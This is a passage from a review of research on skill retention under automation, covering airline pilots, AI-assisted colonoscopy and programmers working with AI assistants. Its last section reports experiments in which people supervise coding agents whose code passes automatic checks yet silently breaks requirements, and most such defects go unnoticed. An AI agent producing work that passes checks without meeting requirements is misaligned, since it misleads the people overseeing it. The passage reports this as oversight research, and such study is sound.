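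Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hussain and colleagues, who found that drivers with their hands on the wheel responded sooner to a silent failure, which the car neither detects nor announces. Victor and colleagues found no benefit from holding the wheel, but in their experiments the steering was working normally when the object appeared, so the drivers' hands had nothing unusual to feel. If the steering fails, drivers may get a useful clue through the wheel, as van den Eijkel's pilots seem to have done from the moving control column in icing.

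## Airline pilots: which skills survive years of automated flight

Airline pilots may leave the steering to automation for most of a career, whereas drivers in an experiment do so for half an hour. Pilots are therefore a good group in which to study the retention effect, the possible erosion of skill through long monitoring. Research on the subject began with the simpler case of people who had stopped flying altogether.

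### Four months without flying

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught 26 students at the University of Illinois to fly on instruments in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator. They reported the experiment in 1960 and again in a 1971 article. According to *Degradation of Learned Skills*, Gardlin and Sitterley's 1972 review for NASA, the students had four hours of classes, then one group flew five 50-minute practice sessions and the other flew ten. After about four months away, both groups repeated the mission they had practised.

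To measure control skill, the researchers recorded every ten seconds how far each student had strayed from the correct altitude, airspeed, bank and heading. They also marked each step of the procedures right or wrong, and calculated the loss as the extra errors after the break divided by the number of possible errors. On emergency procedures, the students with less practice made 4.2 more errors after the break, out of about 21 possible, a loss of 20 percent.

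| Procedures | Loss after five sessions | Loss after ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Done without flying at the same time | 28.2% | 20.9% |
| Done while flying | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Emergencies | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| All procedures | 20.1% | 16.5% |

Control skill held up better. After the break, the students with ten practice sessions were reliably worse only at holding their airspeed. Those with five were also worse at holding altitude and bank angle, but the losses were too small to matter in practice. Both groups returned to their earlier level within two to four sessions.

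In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) conclude from this experiment that people must practise cognitive skills often, however well they first learned them, but need only occasional practice at controlling an aircraft. The experiment supports this less strongly than they suggest. They call the participants pilots, but these were students with at most about eight hours in a trainer. More practice also helped with procedures, since the students with ten sessions did better than the others both before and after the break.

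Control skill can fade badly too. Gardlin and Sitterley describe a 1963 experiment by Hammerton, in which 18 people used a thumb joystick to move a spot of light onto a line. The joystick set the spot's acceleration, which made the task hard. Practice cut the time they needed from about 46 seconds to about 10. After six months without practice, those with ordinary training needed about 40 seconds, and those with extra training needed about 19.

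*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, cites a 1972 study by Sitterley and Berge of people controlling a simulated spacecraft. They lost only a moderate amount of control skill in the first three months without practice, but their procedures were much worse after one month. Both had deteriorated by the fourth month.

Gardlin and Sitterley argue that control and procedures differ mainly in how well organised the task is, and are not two different kinds of skill. Each moment of steering leads naturally to the next, while the steps of a procedure often follow no pattern that would help a person remember them. If they are right, people might retain a well-organised procedure as well as they retain steering, and the rule that thinking skills fade and hand skills don't is only a rough guide.

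### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues asked whether years of automated flight have the same effect as months on the ground. The effect might differ because airline pilots keep some practice. Many airlines let them occasionally switch the automation off, and standard procedures require them to check its work. For example, the crew should make its own rough calculation of where to start descending and compare it with the result from the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along a programmed route.

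The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator at NASA, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. The second pilot, who worked for the researchers, did whatever the participant delegated but, unlike a real co-pilot, never pointed out a mistake or suggested a solution.

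To test control skill, the researchers had the pilots fly the same programmed route on autopilot, by hand following the flight director's guidance, and by hand using only the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course for the needle to reach the edge of its scale. The table gives the combined number of speed, altitude and course assignments that pilots missed.

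| Phase | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 | 16 of 144 | 13 of 144 |
| Approach | Not tested | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 3 of 64 | 15 of 64 |

The pilots missed about 6 percent of assignments with the flight director and 10 percent on raw data. Most of the errors were in speed. The worst results came in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. On raw data the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in that phase, compared with 2 of 32 when they had the flight director and automatic throttle. (A sentence in the paper gives these results the other way round, but the counts are clear.)

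Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' control skills were mostly intact but somewhat rusty. All 16 pilots said they had practised raw-data flying thoroughly in early training, but only two still did it at least sometimes.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate with VOR beacons, the ground radio stations pilots used before flight computers. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven of the 16 were wrong about the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway has to climb away. Six then flew the wrong heading, four had set the wrong course for the final approach, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

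The pilots still knew how to use the equipment. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it. They made their serious errors when they had to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. The computer normally does this for them and shows the result on a map. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this picture without help was "flat-out intellectual work".

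### Three faulty instruments and no warning

The 747-400 has a system that detects instrument failures and alerts the crew. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled these alerts and introduced three faults. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in the second, the heading indicator was wrong. Correct readings for both were available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed indicator wrong.

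| Faulty reading | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots said that something was wrong in 47 of 48 encounters with a fault. They correctly diagnosed 37 of the faults, and they often went off course or came close to a stall whether or not they found the cause.

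When the altimeter failed, checking the other altimeters often did not keep pilots from following the faulty reading. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, which set off an alert. The 12 included all five pilots who did not look at the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who did. Those seven presumably looked too late or did not act on what they saw.

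Of the 16 pilots, 15 diagnosed the airspeed fault, and 15 also flew slowly enough to trigger the stick shaker, a device that rattles the controls to warn of a stall. When it first went off, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the other eight set it off between four and 13 times before resolving the problem.

Casner and colleagues recorded whether pilots spoke up but did not report how long they took. Some of those who strayed from their altitude may have noticed only when the alert sounded, and the stick shaker would have made it obvious to anyone that something was wrong. Pilots could therefore have been slow to detect problems even though they spoke up almost 100 percent of the time.

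The pilots also appear to have been flying by hand when the instruments failed, since according to the paper they followed the faulty altimeter instead of the flight director. If so, the experiment does not show how well they would notice a fault while watching an autopilot. Van den Eijkel's pilots could feel ice through the control column, but touch could not help these pilots much because a wrong altimeter does not change how an aircraft handles.

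### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, such as planning ahead, or about something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20 percent of the answers when the autopilot was flying, 11.7 percent when pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent when they flew by hand on raw data. When the pilots had to navigate without the computer, the share fell from 20 to 5 percent.

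Designers had expected automation to give pilots more time to plan ahead. Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler examined whether it did in a companion study that used the same simulator sessions. They found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered when little was happening, according to *Use It or Lose It*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation (Werfelman, 2015).

Mind-wandering had no clear relation to errors in controlling the aircraft. But pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, more often during the airspeed failure (r = .76). Mind-wandering was associated with about 31 percent of the variation between pilots in navigation errors and 58 percent in stall warnings.

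Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 pilots. A standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about .09 to .83 for the navigation result and .42 to .91 for the stall warnings, so the link with navigation could be anywhere from negligible to very strong.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually let their minds wander while the automation flies get less mental practice, so their thinking skills deteriorate. This is plausible, and it would mean that pilots can keep a skill by closely following the computer's work, without doing it by hand. But the researchers measured thoughts on one day, not over a career. A pilot who was tired that day, or who had never been very interested in navigation, might both daydream more and cope worse with a faulty instrument.

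### Does fault detection fade faster than handling?

In the 2014 experiment, pilots were best at noticing that something was wrong. They were weaker at checking other instruments, diagnosing the fault and keeping the aircraft where it should be while they did so. These results do not support a common summary of this research, that pilots lose the skill of detecting faults faster than the skill of handling the aircraft.

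The word "faster" has even less support, because nobody measured how quickly the skills declined. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no record of how well the pilots had navigated or diagnosed faults earlier in their careers and no comparison group that had flown less automated aircraft. Perhaps half of all 747 pilots could never have worked out why a heading indicator was wrong. As Strauch observed about the Columbus crash, automation can hide a weakness that a pilot has always had.

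The comparison between handling and thinking is also uneven. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but none ever practised navigating by beacon without the computer's help. Handling skills lasted better, but this may reflect the amount of practice as much as the type of skill. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so a 10 percent error rate in hand-flying and a 23 percent failure rate in diagnosis don't show that one skill has declined more than the other.

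Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included practice at handling strange instrument readings, and they did no better on any of the three faults than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not teach pilots how to approach an unfamiliar one. With groups this small, though, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit.

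*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) wrongly credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills decline by about 30 percent over four months without practice. The four-month interval comes from the Illinois students, and the 747 pilots had not stopped flying.

The error matters because Leonidov uses the figure in a formula for how often pilots should train. The formula assumes that skill falls by the same proportion in every month without practice:

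R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the skill at the start, t is the time without practice and λ is the rate of decline. If 70 percent of a skill remains after four months, λ is 0.089 per month, and the skill falls below Leonidov's minimum of 80 percent after about two and a half months. A training schedule based on that calculation would rest on a number that nobody measured.

Nearly half the pilots failed to diagnose the heading fault, the worst result of the three faults. Werfelman's article also makes diagnosis look better than it was by describing the heading fault as the easiest to diagnose, with only one pilot failing. That was the result for the airspeed fault.

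### Handling fades too

Other researchers looked more closely at hand-flying and found that this skill does depend on recent practice. Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline for *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, a Cranfield University doctoral thesis that led to a 2010 journal article. In a simulator, each pilot flew an approach by hand in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud then forced them to abandon the landing and climb away on the remaining engine.

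An examiner judged that 78 percent of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 percent flew only tolerably. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed on 15. All the pilots had just passed their annual check in the same simulator, so even the weaker ones were legally competent. The check had also given them some practice, which probably made the group look better than it would on an ordinary day.

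The pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month, with an average of three. Those who had flown more held a steadier airspeed on the approach (r = −.436 between the number of manual approaches and airspeed variation). Total flying hours made no significant difference. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than practice accumulated over a career, and that even pilots who had spent years in older aircraft could lose manual flying skill.

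His evidence for the first part of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. He tested dozens of measures and found 12 that were linked to recent hand-flying and six that were linked to career hours in less automated aircraft. But he used a one-sided test for recent practice, which is easier to pass, and a two-sided test for career experience. Under the two-sided test, only about five of the 12 links with recent practice remain, which is close to the six for career experience. The link between recent practice and airspeed is one of those that remain. It is also the most important, because airspeed reflects what the aircraft did and not just how the pilot moved the controls, and poor speed control is a common factor in accidents that investigators blame on handling.

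The direction of cause is also uncertain, because pilots partly choose how often to disconnect the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may enjoy doing it. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) largely avoided this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. They tested 126 pilots whom a European airline's scheduling department had selected at random. Some flew short routes in the Airbus A320, and others flew long routes in the larger A340.

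In *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, the four groups compare as follows:

| Group | Number | Average flying hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| A320 captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| A340 first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| A340 captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulator approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director. Short-haul pilots stayed closer to the ideal path than long-haul pilots. Route length predicted accuracy better than total flight hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

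The two fleets also corrected their errors differently. Haslbeck and colleagues distinguish pilots who keep correcting small deviations, so that the aircraft weaves around the ideal path, from pilots who accept a small, steady error. When controlling descent, 78 percent of short-haul pilots made continual corrections, compared with 57 percent of long-haul pilots. Accepting a steady error takes less effort and can be reasonable, but pilots who made continual corrections tended to end up closer to the path.

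This is the best evidence that handling skills fade in working airline pilots, but the fleets flew different simulators, and the larger aircraft may be harder to fly precisely even though Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Long-haul pilots also lack practice mainly because they make fewer flights, not because they use more automation on each one. The result shows what happens when pilots rarely land an aircraft, which is only part of how automation changes their work.

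These findings conflict with Casner's less than they first appear to. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was 300 feet or 10 knots out, or when the needle hit the edge of its scale, so straying 250 feet from an assigned altitude did not count. Ebbatson and Haslbeck measured every deviation, so they could detect a loss of precision that Casner's scoring would miss. Together, the studies suggest that pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but usually stay within safe limits, at least in a simulator when they know someone is testing them.

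Pilots' opinions of their own skills are a poor substitute for these measurements. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought that flying automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills, but the examiner marked down only 22 percent. Airline pilots in an earlier study by Gillen instead overestimated their skills, rating them highly but flying basic manoeuvres below the standard for certification. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation reports that some airlines have added simulator sessions in response to such problems.

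Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, examined reports that pilots voluntarily sent to NASA about approaches that went wrong while they were flying by hand. He found no significant difference between pilots of traditional aircraft and pilots of aircraft with advanced cockpits. However, pilots decide for themselves what to report, and many may not report an approach that was merely untidy, so the result is weak evidence that automation does not harm manual flying skill.

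Ebbatson's interviews with expert pilots also suggest that hand skills and thinking skills are hard to separate. The experts said they fly by predicting what the aircraft will do next, using an internal model refined over years, which leaves their minds free for other things. Pilots with a poorer model have to keep correcting and have less attention to spare. If so, rusty handling could also make pilots worse at diagnosing faults, even if they know the instruments as well as ever. Bainbridge had made a similar point about plant operators.

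### Measuring the loss of thinking skills

A few researchers have tried to supply the comparisons that Casner's study lacked. In her master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) studied how people plan light-aircraft flights. She and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, published this research as an article in 2020. Volz first interviewed pilots and watched them plan a flight, and identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to fade. In a second study, participants planned flights in five trials using a hand-operated flight calculator or tablet software, and the groups relied on the automation to different degrees.

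In Volz's flight-planning experiment, participants' calculation and estimation skills had deteriorated after nine weeks. Those who returned to the manual method after a break took longer and had a higher workload. Using the automated aid did not maintain their skills. This suggests that pilots may not keep a skill simply by working alongside a machine that does the job, though they might keep it by checking every step the machine takes, as Casner suggested. Volz tested the same people repeatedly, so she could observe a decline that Casner and colleagues could only infer. But because she studied flight planning, her experiment cannot show whether people who lose these skills become worse at noticing a fault in the air.

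In *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), a report by the aerospace company Honeywell for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues compared 24 pilots of Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Eight were flying regularly, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. They all flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, during which air traffic control changed its instructions and the pilots had to make decisions about speed and height.

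Pilots were most likely to have lost knowledge of the automation itself, such as what the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer do and how they affect one another. They seemed to lose some of their ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates, but better retained their ability to predict, plan and communicate. Pilots who had been away for 12 to 24 months gathered and combined information and made estimates slightly less often.

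Lubold and colleagues also concluded that time away may not have been the only cause. With eight pilots in each group, differences between individuals could easily hide an effect of absence or look like one. The pilots who had been away had also lost practice at everything, including monitoring. A pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on keeps up the knowledge of the automation that these pilots were losing, but may lose the ability to fly without it.

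None of these studies tests the second half of Bainbridge's argument, that people who lose a skill become worse monitors. They measure what pilots can still do without the automation, not how well they monitor it.

### What regulators ask of airlines

Under American rules, a pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but must stop flying on instruments, which takes more thought, after six months without practice. Casner and colleagues see the influence of the Illinois experiment in these rules. Airline pilots face stricter limits, including a requirement for three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

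Regulators have encouraged manual flying, according to Leonidov, who works for VietJet Air. In 2013 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines include it in every pilot's recurrent training and encourage it on ordinary flights where conditions allow. The FAA issued similar advice that year and also emphasised training in switching between automated and manual flight. In 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as they safely can.

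The only firm requirements Leonidov lists are yearly proficiency checks and, since 2019, training in how to prevent and recover from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally reaches a dangerous attitude or speed. He says current rules do not require regular manual flying practice between the yearly checks. Examiners usually see only a short period of hand-flying within a longer exercise, and checks on ordinary flights mainly assess whether pilots follow procedures and work well together.

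Regulators' advice on monitoring is less specific. *Pilot Handling Skills*, an unofficial reference page for pilots, says that operators should train crews to a set standard in how people respond when the automation behaves abnormally. Such a standard would address the weakness that Casner and colleagues found more closely than a minimum number of landings does, because a pilot can make any number of landings without having to work out which of two altimeters is wrong.

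The landing requirement may also be too low to keep manual flying precise. The A340 first officers in Haslbeck's sample averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, which is more than twice the American minimum. Yet long-haul pilots flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest extra training for long-haul crews, or letting pilots alternate between short and long routes.

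Practising manual flying on ordinary flights can be risky. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to Nottingham East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was good. They had not set the flight director correctly, so it gave no command to descend. They switched it off and continued on raw data. The aircraft swung about the correct path and lost too much speed, and its tail struck the runway. The pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a "catch 22" in which they risk mistakes if they turn the automation off and lose their skills if they leave it on.

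A simulator removes that risk, and Casner and colleagues cite evidence that pilots can maintain thinking skills on computer-based simulators, which need not be expensive. They also suggest that airlines could promote more active monitoring, in which pilots follow each step the automation takes. But they doubt whether training can make people much better at this, because it is hard to stay focused on a system that almost never fails. They also note that their reassuring results on hand-flying apply only to pilots who learned it thoroughly. If airlines cut back that early training, the next generation may have less skill to retain.

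## Colonoscopy and programming: two tests of skill after working with AI

Casner and colleagues tested each airline pilot only once, so they could not show how much skill the pilots had lost. A study of Polish doctors came closer to measuring such a loss, because it had results from before and after an AI system was introduced. The doctors perform colonoscopies, passing a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the video while the doctor watches.

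### Finding growths without AI

Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors who used AI regularly still did many colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided colonoscopies with those the same doctors had done in the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

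Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4 percent). The drop of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = .0089), and only four of the doctors improved.

This detection rate depends on both the doctor and the patients. It is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. Suppose 40 percent of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds one in 71 percent of those patients, which gives a rate of 28.4 percent. The rate could drop to 22.4 percent because the doctor now finds adenomas in only 56 percent of the patients who have them, or because only 31.5 percent of the new patients have an adenoma.

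More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower in the later patients. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and for more than a third of patients the records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy.

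A bigger disruption came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colon cancer screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, although the extra patients could have filled the time that screening used to take. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether they hurried.

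The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, more than they found without it but less than the 28.4 percent they had found unaided before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. But a change in the patients would also lower the rates both with and without AI. The drop from the original rate is small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show which explanation is right.

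The fall was also uneven. The rates for the second period in this table follow from the totals in the paper:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unaided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.9 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Doctors there may have had the most skill to lose, but rates would also tend to fall after an unusually good three months. Without Centre 3, the overall fall is from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, which is not significant at the 5 percent level (p ≈ .09). Dropping the most extreme centre after seeing the results is bound to shrink the effect, so this check shows only how much the finding depends on one clinic.

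The researchers reply that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. That is reasonable, but their experience also makes it surprising that AI could so quickly erode a skill built over nearly three decades. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible, when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If they are right, the doctors had a problem of attention rather than forgetting, like the people who backed up the engine automation, and might recover quickly once the AI was gone.

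### What happened when the AI was taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested that in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, a growth on the colon wall, of at least 5 millimetres.

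The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Three of them had a higher rate afterwards than before AI, and three had a lower rate. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. The difference between the first and last phases was not significant in either group.

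Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian measure, unlike the Polish one, also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could overlook a loss that mainly affected smaller growths. The Polish loss may have been of this kind, because the number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, hardly changed there (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

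The Norwegian finding of no change is also less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

There is little other evidence on colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal, but doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead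 to a loss of skills* (2025), published when the Polish paper appeared, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

These findings concern a narrow version of the retention effect, whether doctors can still find growths by themselves. On AI days the doctors were backing up an automatic detector, but neither study measured how often they caught a growth that the AI had missed. The Polish study therefore cannot show that working with AI made them worse at monitoring it.

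### Learning a programming library with an assistant

The Polish doctors had learned their skill long before the AI arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked whether people acquire a skill at all if AI helps them from the start. The skill they studied was programming with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once.

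Researchers randomly divided 52 programmers, none of whom had used Trio, into two groups of 26. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One had to print a message every second while other parts of the program ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. One group also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, explain what code does and answer questions about concepts.

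The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17 percent). The difference was significant (p = .010), but with 52 people its size is uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four people in the other group ran out of time and nobody in the AI group did.

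The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors, and smallest on the code-reading questions. This is the most important result for supervising AI, but it is also one of the less certain ones, because Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison in advance and each type of question made up only part of a 14-question quiz.

Their explanation is that people learned to debug by making mistakes. The typical programmer in the group without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. The group without AI also ran into more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio, which the quiz covered. The experiment gives some support to Bainbridge's claim that knowledge develops only through use with feedback, although the researchers did not vary the number of errors directly.

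### Delegating and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
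| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the people who had worked without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. Since both groups had the same assistant, the lower scores may come from handing over the thinking rather than from having AI available.

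But participants chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who already understood the ideas behind Trio may have needed only a quick conceptual question, while one who was lost may have asked the AI to fix everything. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the study that the analysis does not show that the way people used AI caused the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign people to ask the AI for explanations or to delegate the work to it.

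People who pasted the AI's code scored about the same on the quiz as people who typed it out by hand. Both groups left the decisions to the AI. If practice at controlling makes people better monitors, the useful part of that practice in programming is probably deciding what to write and finding out when it is wrong.

The experiment did not measure what people remembered a month later, because the quiz came straight after the programming, which took at most 35 minutes. The researchers told people to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn. People might take more care at work, or they might face the same pressure from a deadline. The result also seems to conflict with the cancer-diagnosis experiment, in which people who trained with AI later did better alone. This may be because people given an AI prediction still had to make the diagnosis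 themselves, whereas the coding assistant could finish the task for them.

The assistant is also out of date, since programmers now often use agents that edit and run code themselves. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, reports that in 41 percent of cases the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the user kept. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because they require even less of the user.

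Like the joystick transfer experiment, this one gave two groups different practice and then the same test. It is therefore evidence about the training effect, or at least about whether people acquire the error-finding skill they would need to monitor AI-written code. But the test was a quiz in which nobody had to notice an AI going wrong.

### Supervising a coding agent

A direct comparison would randomly assign programmers to write code or to supervise an agent, put the same kind of hidden fault into both groups' work, and record who noticed it. A search of the literature up to November 2026 found no such experiment. Three experiments from 2026 each cover part of this design.

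*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) is the closest study. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

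| Program | Errors found | Average time per error | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 60 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | 12.7% |

People checking their own code were faster and found more errors without flagging more correct code as wrong, so they were not just more willing to call something an error. The difference between their own code and the chatbot's was barely significant (p = .043) and much smaller than the difference between the chatbot's code and unseen code. Prompting the chatbot and combining its answers evidently taught people a lot about the resulting code. People who copied more of the chatbot's code took longer to find each error.

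The chatbot also saved about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute of searching. On these figures, it was well worth using unless the extra missed errors were serious.

Oertel and colleagues measured how well people knew one program, which is closer to Bainbridge's idea of knowing the plant's current state than to a general skill. Participants said they spotted 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent for the chatbot's code. Remembering the original helps only if the program was right before the researchers changed it. An AI's mistakes are usually there from the start, so the user has no correct version to remember.

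In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game either with an agent that edited the code directly or by writing the code themselves with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group built better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. They did not do clearly worse when asked how the game would behave if someone changed a piece of the code, which was the question most similar to spotting a fault. The experiment shows that people learn less about their code when they supervise an agent, but it did not test whether supervising makes them miss the agent's failures, because the students never had to find an error.

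*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did require people to catch an agent's failures, but nobody wrote the code by hand for comparison. Thirty-six people each supervised a coding agent through six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

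The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their success rate rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen the actual results of their earlier work. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it fits the pattern from the engine experiments, in which people who had reason to doubt the automation caught more of its failures.

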